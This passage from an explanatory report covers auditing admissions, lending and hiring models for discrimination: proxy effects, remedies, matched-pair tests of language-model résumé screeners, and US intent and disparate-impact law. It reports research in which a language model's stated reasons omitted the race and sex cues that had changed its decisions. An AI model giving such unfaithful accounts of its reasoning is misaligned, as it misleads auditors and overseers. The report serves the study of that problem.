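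The university could favour applicants from underrepresented minorities until the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling. The researchers retrained the model without the 12 inputs for race and ethnicity. They also tried removing the applicant's intended subject and, separately, 29 inputs that an applicant cannot control, including race, sex, family background and type of school.

| Inputs removed | Underrepresented minorities in top pool | Low-income applicants in top pool |
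|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% |
| Race and ethnicity | 20% | 26% |
| Intended subject | 52% | 32% |
| Everything an applicant cannot control | 15% | 16% |

Underrepresented minorities made up 16 per cent of all applicants, so without race in the model, their share of the top pool was only slightly higher than their share of applicants. Removing race barely raised the top pool's average test score, from the equivalent of about 1480 to 1490 out of 1600 on the SAT. With or without race in the model, about half of the top pool had actually won a place or a spot on the waiting list.

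Removing race also made individual results less predictable. Lee and colleagues retrained each model 1,000 times on random samples of the past applications. With race included, 9 per cent of applicants were almost always in the top pool and 31 per cent moved in and out of it from one version to the next. Without race, those shares were 5 and 42 per cent. An auditor who compares only one model trained with an input and one trained without it may therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the input. Repeating the training many times avoids this problem.

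The experiment holds people's behaviour constant, but a real change of policy can alter it. Applicants may write more about their backgrounds in their essays, and colleges may give more weight to family income. Lee and colleagues write that, in the first enrolment figures after the ruling, many selective colleges reported fewer students from underrepresented minorities, some far fewer, but others did not.

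Colleges have reacted this way before. In 2006 the University of California, Los Angeles, which could not legally consider race, redesigned its admissions amid protests over its low Black enrolment. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, found that the university's decisions then shifted within each racial group towards applicants who resembled those from underrepresented minorities. The university had stopped using race but still had a reason to favour characteristics correlated with it.

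### How a dropped input comes back

An auditor can blank out an input without changing the rest of the model to measure how much the model relies on it. But a developer who has to stop using that input will usually train a new model, which can rely more on other inputs that correlate with the missing one.

Suppose readers at the invented college take 15 points from the score of every applicant in J but treat legacies like anybody else. A developer trains a model to predict the readers' scores from legacy status alone. J applicants make up 24 per cent of the non-legacies but only 5 per cent of the legacies. The average penalty is 3.6 points for non-legacies and 0.7 for legacies, so the model gives legacies a 2.9-point bonus that no reader intended.

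This is the omitted-variable bias that can mislead an auditor, now at work inside the model. If the readers' scores follow

*Y* = α + β*X* + φ*Z* + ε

where *X* is an input and *Z* is 1 for members of J, a model trained without *Z* gives *X* a weight of β + φδ instead of β. Here δ is the difference that one unit of *X* makes to the probability of belonging to J. In the example β is 0, φ is −15 and δ is −0.193, which gives the bonus of 2.9.

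How much of the penalty returns depends on how well the remaining inputs predict group membership. Legacy status predicts it poorly, so the gap between the groups' average scores is 0.6 points, compared with 15 in the readers' scores. If the file instead contains parents' names that identify 80 per cent of J applicants and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, the gap is 8.4 points. In a linear model like this one, the fraction of the penalty that returns equals *R*², the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining inputs explain. *R*² is 0.04 for legacy status and 0.56 for the names.

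This helps explain why removing a trait had so little effect at Facebook and such a large effect in the admissions model. Facebook had extensive records of its users' online behaviour, and the people on the researchers' lists differed from the general population mainly in the trait itself. The admissions model had no names, contact details or letters of recommendation, and many factors besides race affected who got in.

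An auditor can use the same effect as a test by putting the trait back and seeing which weights change. In the example, the weight on legacy status falls from 2.9 to zero, so legacy status had been standing in for the group. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats such a shift as direct evidence of a proxy and suggests that insurers could use the test to meet New York's rules. But the test cannot always identify the right input because, as Tschantz points out, two inputs can predict an outcome equally well even if only one is close to its cause.

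Removing one of several related inputs can even increase disparity. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes an experiment on artificial data in which two inputs jointly revealed the trait and the outcome depended mainly on whether they matched. After the researchers dropped one input and retrained the model, the measured disparity rose from 14.0 to 24.8 per cent.

### Including the trait, then averaging it out

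One remedy is to use the trait while training the model but not while scoring applicants. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) develops this method for cases where the law forbids using race, sex or age but the other inputs correlate with them. The paper illustrates it with data from an American programme for choosing which unemployed people to refer for help finding work.

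The developer first trains the model with the trait included. This gives the trait its own weight, φ, so the other inputs no longer have to carry its effect. To score an applicant, the developer keeps the weights on those other inputs but replaces the applicant's own value of *Z* with the average for the whole pool:

score = α + β*X* + φ*Z̄*

At the invented college, *Z̄* is 0.2, so every applicant loses 3 points, whatever their group. Legacy status has a weight of zero, and the 15-point penalty no longer affects anyone's rank.

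Insurers have a version for models that do not simply add up their inputs, which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) credits to Lindholm and colleagues. It starts with a prediction *f*(*x*, *z*) for a customer with characteristics *x* in each group *z*. A model trained without the trait effectively weights these predictions by the probability that this customer belongs to each group, while the corrected price uses the groups' shares of all customers:

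unaware price = Σ P(*z* | *x*) *f*(*x*, *z*)

corrected price = Σ P(*z*) *f*(*x*, *z*)

Only the weights differ. Under the unaware price, a customer pays more for resembling members of a high-cost group.

Pope and Sydnor's method can remove proxy effects while predicting better than a model that drops the contentious inputs, according to their paper's abstract. Prince and Schwarcz list models that isolate the predictive power of permitted inputs as one possible legal requirement. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose two similar corrections and test them on New York City pretrial data. Both corrections use race to estimate the model but leave out the individual defendant's race when making a decision, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*.

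Averaging out the trait removes only the effect the model assigns to the trait itself. Suppose the readers had also given every legacy 10 points, regardless of group. Those points would stay in the model, and because N has more legacies, its average score would still be 2 points higher than J's. So the method would have left Yale's legacy preference in place. It would also keep a prejudiced personal rating, since the rating would predict the readers' decisions even with group held constant.

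The basic version also assumes that an input means the same thing for everyone. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a simulation of college admissions in which test scores and other inputs predicted later grades differently for Black and white students. A model without race put some students in the second-highest tenth for risk of poor grades, while a model with race put them in the lowest. Using race in scoring let the simulated college admit more minority students while keeping average grades the same. A developer who averages race out loses some of the information that made this possible.

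A stricter remedy requires the two groups' scores to have the same distribution. Generali Lince and colleagues explain that if the developer cannot use the trait when scoring, the best such model has to rely on how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. The model then makes group averages equal by inferring the trait that the developer left out.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

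A company can instead train many models and choose one with a smaller gap, because models with almost the same accuracy often make their mistakes about different people. The choice of inputs, the sample of training data and even the random numbers used in training can change who gets a loan. If the new model serves the company's purpose about as well as the original, it is a less discriminatory alternative, which American law may require the company to adopt.

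To run the search, the developer sets a minimum accuracy, trains a range of models, discards those that fall short, and compares the selection rates of the rest. The developer then checks the chosen model on applicants whose records weren't used to train or choose it, because the smallest gap in selection rates among many models is partly due to luck.

In practice many lenders do much less. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists who work on lending in the United States. Most of those who described their methods removed one input at a time and retrained the model. This can miss a gap that two inputs create together, as the boarding school example shows. A few described training thousands of models and picking the one with the smallest gap among those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the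 best.

Companies may also refuse any loss of accuracy. One interviewee said that modellers would call a difference of 0.000001 in the AUC meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Business managers usually make the final decision, and they can reject the alternative and accept the legal risk.

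Many lenders also keep group data away from the people who build their models because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model after it failed a test, though they were not allowed to see the results. The same fear discourages lenders from using methods such as Pope and Sydnor's, which need data on the trait during training.

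Black and colleagues found that visits from government examiners did more than the threat of lawsuits to make lenders run these tests. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises many lenders, has removed liability for disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination. The researchers note that courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still prohibits disparate impact.

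Even a willing company needs to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for searches that retrain the same kind of model with random variations. If each new model costs *c* and the company values each unit of reduction in the gap at *b*, it can stop once

expected reduction from one more model ≤ *c* / *b*

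A company that spends $50 on each model and values a one-percentage-point reduction in the gap at $5,000 would stop when another model would reduce the gap by no more than 0.01 points on average. The company cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. A court or regulator could use that limit to check whether the company stopped too soon.

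In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. A basic search therefore takes little compute. But the company chooses *b*, and a company that puts little value on reducing the gap can stop almost at once.

A plaintiff who proposes an alternative after the fact faces a different difficulty, because good results on existing data prove very little. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows why. A rule could approve everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, and also approve every recent applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap in approval rates between groups of recent applicants, but it would be useless for deciding about anyone new. The paper argues that a court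 has to judge how an alternative would perform in future, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original.

The same paper proves that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in the worst case. It argues that a useful search is probably still possible, since a company does not need the best possible model. In some of its experiments, randomly generated alternatives reduced the gap on new data without lowering performance.

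How far the gap can fall depends on the groups' repayment rates and on how accurate the model has to be. Suppose that 400 of 800 N applicants and 80 of 200 J applicants would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve 50 per cent of N and 40 per cent of J. To close the gap by approving more J applicants, the lender would have to approve 20 who would not repay, which would reduce the model's accuracy to 98 per cent. Real models make many more mistakes than that, so a lender may be able to reduce the gap by changing which applicants the mistakes affect.

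The result of a search also depends on what the models are trained to predict. Suppose the invented college trains models to predict its past decisions, and legacy status is the only useful input. Predicting admission for every legacy and rejection for everyone else is right 72 per cent of the time. Without legacy status, the best a model can do is predict rejection for everyone, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A college that allowed a 2 per cent loss of accuracy would discard that model and keep the preference. If the models predicted students' grades instead, and legacies did no better than anyone else, dropping legacy status would not reduce accuracy.

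## Testing models that read essays, letters and résumés

Colleges and employers now use language models to score essays, letters and résumés, the same sort of material from which Yale's readers judged character. A developer can remove legacy status from a table by deleting a column, but there is no equivalent fix for an essay, because almost any detail in it can carry information about the writer's background.

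### What text reveals without a name

Employers often remove names before screening. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could still infer ethnicity and sex. They generated 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one sex. One version might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, another Mandarin and building custom PCs. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.93 to nearly 1 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for sex.

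The language line alone revealed ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 0.97 with that line and 0.13 without it. Sex was revealed by several weak clues combined. The score rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, 0.86 when they added volunteering and 0.98 when they added hobbies. They deliberately chose stereotyped details, so an ordinary résumé would probably reveal less.

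Subject matter and style also differ between groups. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, a study of applications to the University of California, found that essays correlated more strongly with family income than SAT scores did (discussed in Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*). Richer applicants tended to write about topics such as human nature, and poorer applicants about topics such as tutoring groups.

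Dialect can also affect how models judge applicants. Tan and colleagues cite research in which models treated transcripts of Indian job interviews less favourably than British ones because of how the speakers used language. In some languages, grammar alone can reveal an applicant's gender, a concern that *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) raises about German résumés. The job title "Lehrerin", for example, means a female teacher.

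### How a matched-pair test works

A matched-pair test checks whether one of these cues changes a decision. The auditor makes two copies of a file and changes only the cue, for example by replacing a name common among white Americans with one common among Black Americans. The auditor has the model score each copy separately, repeats this with many files and compares the results. Joe Collier ran a matched-pair test at St George's with a single applicant, but he changed sex and ethnicity together.

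Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two of the best-known experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. A model that scores each file in isolation cannot notice that two résumés are identical, as an employer might.

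When the model gives a yes or no answer, only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. If *b* pairs favour the white name, *c* pairs favour the Black name, and there are *n* pairs altogether, then

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

and, if the name makes no difference, the standard error is about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The gap is 2.1 points and the standard error 0.16, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 100 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and an auditor could easily miss the gap.

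### What recent tests found

A model's racial bias can depend on the prompt that accompanies a résumé. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed and an instruction not to discriminate. With a short prompt, four open models, which anyone can download, had racial gaps of 2 points or less. When the prompt also included the employer's name, the job's location and text from Meta's careers page, the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same text.

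Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before each answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding one line that listed the candidate as a member of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white but are in the same two cities and have broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse. A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige, so this result alone does not show what the models were responding to.

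Gao and colleagues tested newer models, up to April 2026, with invented candidates for about 6,000 real job advertisements. A positive number in the table means the model favoured white candidates or men.

| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
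| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured white candidates, and the largest racial gap among them was 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality, but their panel included only one model from 2023, which is limited evidence for that sequence. Their prompt also gave only the firm, job title, location and date, much like the short prompts with which Karvonen and Marks found little bias. GPT-5.4-mini might show more bias if the prompt included a careers page.

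*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), however, cites a 2024 test in which systems that used language models to retrieve résumés reproduced many of the racial and gender gaps of older hiring software. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that most of the recent tests find a preference for women, but that ChatGPT repeated the gendered language of job advertisements when screening for jobs in male-dominated fields.

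Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on the Singapore résumés, which had no names, and found a different pattern. When the models compared each version directly with the original résumé, a model's win rates for its best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men ranked highest overall, while Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. When the models scored each résumé separately, the men's versions ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups.

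The two studies differed in country, model and cue, so they don't contradict each other. But an auditor who swapped only names could approve a model that marks candidates down for speaking Tamil.

Some of the added details might be relevant to a job. For example, an employer could reasonably think that robotics club membership shows technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a comparison in which only the languages differed, for jobs that required no particular language. The Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested.

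Small differences in score can also decide who reaches a shortlist. All the résumés for a given job had the same qualifications, so every group should have tied for the top score. But on average, a group had a résumé among the top scorers for only about 30 per cent of jobs. Much of that shortfall affected every group, but it shows how easily an irrelevant line on a résumé could keep someone from getting an interview.

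### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

An auditor who relies on a model's explanations can miss its bias. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. They found 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed the decision. Neither race nor sex appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning for any of them.

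In one pair, the résumé described about twenty years of technical work in the military. The model accepted the candidate when the name was Tamika Williams, calling the skills transferable, but rejected the same résumé when the name was Todd Baker, citing the military background and the lack of modern technology experience. Each explanation is plausible on its own, and only comparing them shows that the model counted the same facts in favor of one candidate and against the other.

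Asking models for explanations did not reliably make their decisions fairer either. In the Singapore tests, asking for two or three sentences of reasons slightly increased the average gap between groups, from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons, although some models improved.

### Probing a model's internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each layer. An auditor can probe for a trait by checking whether the activations differ systematically between groups. Karvonen and Marks ran invented scenarios through each model, averaged the activations separately for scenarios about Black people and scenarios about white people, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to race. They found a direction for sex the same way.

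They then suppressed the signal while the model read real résumés. If **v** is an activation, **u** is the direction scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited activation is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

For example, if the activations average 4 along this direction for Black people and 2 for white people, the edit sets every activation to 3 along it and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers applied the edit to every word or part of a word at every layer.

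Suppressing the race signal in the four open models reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap in the college test, although the researchers had found the signal's direction using scenarios that did not involve those colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were using the college partly as a proxy for race. The change in decisions showed that the models used race, whereas a probe alone would have shown only that they could detect it.

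The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. One model, Gemma-3 12B, accepted 54 per cent of candidates in the realistic setting before the edit and 67 per cent after it. Closing a gap between groups should not require such a large rise, so the edit probably changed something else about how the model judged résumés.

The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside auditors don't have for GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

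### A model that rates personal qualities

The model that Lira and colleagues built is the closest modern counterpart to Yale's "character" score. They write that Columbia began requiring a personal essay a century ago so that its officers could look for "good character", when its dean worried about losing students from "homes of refinement". As a remedy, they replaced a single judgement of character with seven defined qualities: prosocial purpose (wanting to help others), leadership, teamwork, learning, perseverance, intrinsic motivation and goal pursuit.

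The researchers used 309,594 applications from 2008 and 2009, with names and other identifying details removed. Each included an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or job. Five trained research assistants marked which qualities they found in 3,131 of the essays, and 36 admissions officers did the same after brief training. The researchers then trained a separate language model for each quality and each type of rater, and applied the models to the remaining essays.

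The officers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their reliability ranged from 0.60 for prosocial purpose to 0.15 for goal pursuit. On average, their ratings correlated at 0.28 with each other and 0.60 with the model's scores. The model can match the officers better than they match each other because it learns what many raters have in common, while their individual quirks tend to cancel out. It would also learn a prejudice that most of them shared.

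When Lira and colleagues tested their models for fairness, the models matched the human ratings about equally well for different groups. The scores differed little by race, sex, parents' education or type of school, with an average gap of less than 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardised tests. The main exception was that women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men on prosocial purpose, as they did in the human ratings. The scores predicted graduation equally well across groups.

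They predicted graduation only weakly. About 78 per cent of the students graduated within six years. With test scores, activities and background held equal, a score one standard deviation higher on prosocial purpose, as measured by the models trained on officers' ratings, increased the odds of graduating by about 12 per cent. That would raise a 78 per cent chance to 80 per cent. The same step in test scores would raise it to 84 per cent.

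These results are better evidence of fairness than St George's had, since the raters did not see names and the researchers compared the scores with a later outcome. But equal average scores do not rule out a penalty, because the averages could still match if one group wrote stronger essays and the raters marked them down. The same problem made Harvard's personal rating hard to judge. The tests did not cover religion, but an auditor could add it with matched pairs, changing "church youth group" to "synagogue youth group" and scoring each essay again.

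A model can also give a high score to words associated with a trait when the sentence doesn't show that trait. This model gave "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" a very high score for prosocial purpose. To score leadership, it relied on words such as "president" and "captain", which favours applicants whose schools and free time allowed them to hold such positions.

The essays also date from long before applicants could use chatbots. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) estimates that applicants' use of language models rose sharply in 2024, especially among poorer applicants. Greater use was associated with a fall in the predicted chance of admission, and the fall was larger for poorer applicants than for richer ones. A model that was fair on essays from 2008 would need new tests on recent essays.

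The results for native speakers may not hold for people still learning English. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that automated scores for English learners differed from human scores, and that the gaps were larger for a traditional scoring system than for language models.

### Universities that use AI readers

Virginia Tech introduced an AI essay reader for students entering in 2026. Two people used to score every essay. Now one person and one model score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). The university says that the model only confirms the human score and that people make all admissions decisions. Louis Hickman, one of Lira's co-authors, leads the research team.

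Virginia Tech trained the model on past essays and the scoring guide, its enrolment head told the Associated Press (Gecker 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). A second reader protects an applicant when the first human reader and the model disagree. But if past readers marked a group down, the model may have learned to do the same, and it would then agree with a human reader who shares their prejudice. The university says it rigorously tested the model for fairness, but it gives no results by group in its FAQs.

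The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill says on its website that AI programs provide "data points" about applicants' essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application. The university has used automated scores for grammar and writing since 2019, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). Its press office told the newspaper that the score helps reviewers check their own scores. Dialect and schooling affect measures like a grammar score, even though grammar may seem far removed from character.

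Other universities describe more limited uses. North Carolina State University's enrolment head told ABC11 (*AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*) that the university uses AI to summarise key data from the application and transcript before a person reads the essay. Stony Brook uses AI to review transcripts, and officials there told Gecker they were testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. Georgia Tech uses AI for transfer students' transcripts. Summaries have no scores to compare, so an auditor would have to give matched summaries to human readers and compare the readers' ratings.

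At Caltech, a chatbot interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted, and faculty members review the recording. The admissions director told Gecker that the college wants to know whether the work is authentic and whether there is "a level of joy" around it. An auditor can't anonymize the recording just by removing the applicant's name, because it also includes their face and voice.

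### What matched pairs would have shown at Yale

An auditor could have run the same test on Yale's readers by copying an applicant's folder, changing the surname and the parents' names and birthplaces in the copy, and giving the two versions to different readers. Changing only the surname might not have been enough, because a mother's maiden name could still have suggested that the applicant was Jewish.

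The test would not have needed many folders. The three personal ratings that Yale's readers gave the boy in Howe's sample entry had a standard deviation of 1. If that was typical, the average difference over 100 pairs would have had a standard error of 0.14, so a half-point penalty for Jewish applicants would have stood out.

But both copies would have contained the same interview report. Kinkead saw a report on which an alumnus had circled "sensitive", "frail" and "odd" in a printed list of adjectives. If an interviewer chose such words because a boy was Jewish, changing the name afterwards would not have removed them. To test the interviewers, the auditor would have needed pairs of boys alike in everything but religion.

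The test could also have missed the limit on Jewish students. If officials kept the Jewish share near a tenth by adjusting the final list, the readers might have rated both copies equally. To detect the limit, the auditor would have had to follow the pairs through to the committee's decision.

Changing only the surname would not have revealed the legacy preference. Kinkead quotes a reader's comment on a weak applicant: "Except for the fact his father is Yale '33, there's not much here." That applicant would have received the same advantage under a different surname if his file still listed his father as Yale '33. The invented college would pass the test for the same reason, even though its legacy preference lowers J's selection rate. An auditor could instead change the father's college to measure how much an alumni father helps, but would still have to count the alumni fathers in each group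 to learn which group benefits.

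## Deciding whether a proxy is justified, and proving intent

At the invented college, an auditor who removes the legacy preference and repeats the selection finds that J applicants gain 16 places. The auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the college may keep the preference, which depends first on why the college adopted it. If the college didn't adopt it to hold down J's numbers, it may still have to show that the preference serves a legitimate purpose and that no rule with a smaller gap would serve that purpose about as well.

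### How courts infer intent

People who discriminate on purpose seldom admit it, so courts infer their intent from the circumstances. American judges take the factors they consider from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village board voted six to one against rezoning the land. Minorities made up 18 per cent of the Chicago area's population but 40 per cent of the income groups eligible for the homes, so the refusal arguably affected them disproportionately.

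The Court held that a gap of this kind does not by itself violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It can be a starting point, but judges should also consider:

- the historical background, especially earlier acts of discrimination
- the sequence of events that led to the decision
- departures from normal procedure, or from the considerations that usually carry weight
- what the decision-makers said and wrote at the time, including minutes and reports.

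The village won on almost every point. It had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, it handled the request in the usual way, and its minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. The justices wrote that they would have had "a far different case" if the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of plans for integrated housing.

A plaintiff needs to prove only that a discriminatory purpose was one reason for a decision, even if it wasn't the main one. The defendant then has to show that it would have made the same decision without that purpose.

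In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that put military veterans ahead of everyone else for civil service jobs, although more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that a legislature intends to discriminate only if it acts at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Knowing about the harm is therefore not enough to prove intent. A college that keeps a legacy preference while knowing that few minority applicants benefit is in much the same position.

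Occasionally a rule's effect is so stark that judges need little other evidence of intent. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Court struck down an Oklahoma rule that made people pass a literacy test before voting, unless they or an ancestor had been entitled to vote by 1 January 1866. The rule did not mention race, but the date fell before the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870, which forbade states to deny the vote because of race, and the Court could see no other reason for choosing it. Oklahoma then passed a law that let anyone who had voted in 1914 keep the vote and gave other eligible people twelve days to register or lose it for good. The new law, which the Court did not strike down until 1939, carried the old discrimination forward by using its results, much as a model trained on past decisions can.

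Yale's legacy preference also passed an advantage from father to son, but its effect was less stark. Around 1960 only about one applicant in ten was an alumni son, so most Protestant applicants didn't benefit either. The college's wish for donations is another possible explanation for the preference. The U.S. Supreme Court described cases like *Guinn* as rare, so a judge looking at Yale would have wanted documents showing intent.

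### What the Yale and Stanford papers would prove

Yale's documents fit the list well. Synnott found the dean's statistics and correspondence in a file labelled "Jews". The count of Jewish students dates from autumn 1922, and papers on selecting freshmen under the new limit on numbers date from the following March. Arlington Heights lacked this kind of sequence. Corwin's memoranda supply the statements made at the time, and Noyes's wartime report describes a departure from the usual standard for one group.

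Yale could have argued that a housing shortage would have led it to cap the class anyway. That defence is plausible for the cap, but it cannot explain why Noyes set a higher standard for Jewish boys. At Stanford, Glover's memo shows an admissions director setting aside the university's stated policy, and the same page is evidence of why.

A lawsuit against a private college today could not rely on the constitutional guarantee, which binds only governments. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers any college that takes federal money, but it bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin, not religion. Jewish applicants would therefore probably argue that the college discriminated by ancestry. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1987, under a civil rights law of 1866.

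Outsiders did not see these papers for a long time. Synnott did most of her research between 1970 and 1975, about fifty years after the events. She found the "most detailed discussions" of the supposed need for a quota in the records of Yale's dean, its admissions chairman and its registrar. Harvard generally closed its presidents' papers for fifty years and refused to let her see old application forms. Princeton's president in the 1920s reportedly spent the evenings of his last months in office burning his files.

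She found explicit documentation of Harvard's quota in a report at Yale, which Yale's dean wrote in December 1926 after talking to Harvard's admissions chairman. An investigator of a screening model might likewise learn more from a customer's or a contractor's files than from the developer's.

### The records a model leaves behind

Most of the items on the Supreme Court's list have an equivalent in software development.

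| Evidence | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Historical background | Earlier complaints, past audits and results from previous versions |
| Sequence of events | Dated code changes, which show whether developers added an input soon after seeing figures on group shares |
| Departures from normal practice | Skipped reviews, cut-offs that someone changed by hand, and rejected versions that performed better |
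| Statements at the time | Design documents, feature-selection records, messages, and the instructions that staff wrote for a language model |
| The same decision without the motive | Results from models trained without the disputed input |

Rejected versions of a model can be especially useful evidence of intent. Suppose a team trains two equally accurate models, sees that their impact ratios are 0.90 and 0.76, and releases the one with 0.76. That choice needs an explanation, which the team's messages may contain, but it doesn't prove that the team wanted the larger gap.

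Often nobody will have intended a model to use a proxy. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and nobody decides how much each input should count. In the earlier example, a model trained on prejudiced scores gave legacies a bonus of 2.9 points that neither the readers nor the developer had chosen. It makes no sense to ask whether the developer set that weight because of the trait.

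People choose the training target, the inputs and whether to release the model after testing, so a search for intent has to concentrate on those choices. But a developer who copies past decisions without thinking about who made them is careless, and under *Feeney* carelessness is not intent to discriminate. An investigator can't solve this problem by asking a language model for its reasons, because Karvonen and Marks found that race never appeared in the stated reasons, even when it had changed the decision. For learned models, then, more depends on whether the organisation can justify the result.

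### Whether the rule is necessary

The American law on justification comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and added two general aptitude tests in July 1965, on the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect. In North Carolina, 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men had finished high school, which gives the diploma rule an impact ratio of about 0.35.

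The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid most of the cost when employees went back to finish school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company. It had adopted the requirements because it thought they would improve its workforce, but it hadn't studied whether they did, and white employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well.

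Congress wrote a version of this rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

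The same rule covers personal judgements. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a bank had refused a Black employee promotion four times based on its supervisors' opinions. The Supreme Court held that she could challenge such opinions for their disparate impact, as she could a test. An employer that rates "character" would likewise have to defend the rating if it had a disparate impact.

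A hiring model that accurately predicts whom a company used to hire has the same weakness as Duke Power's tests, because nobody has shown that the people the company hired did the job better than the applicants it rejected would have.

Suppose a court applied the employment rule to the invented college, which says that its legacy preference brings in donations. If the college admitted 60 per cent of legacies instead of 80, it could admit 35 per cent of everyone else with the same 405 places, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.88. If donations held up, the milder preference would be a less discriminatory alternative. The court would need figures for what alumni gave at different legacy admission rates, not just the general appeal to loyalty and financial support that Howe made in 1955.

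### The federal retreat

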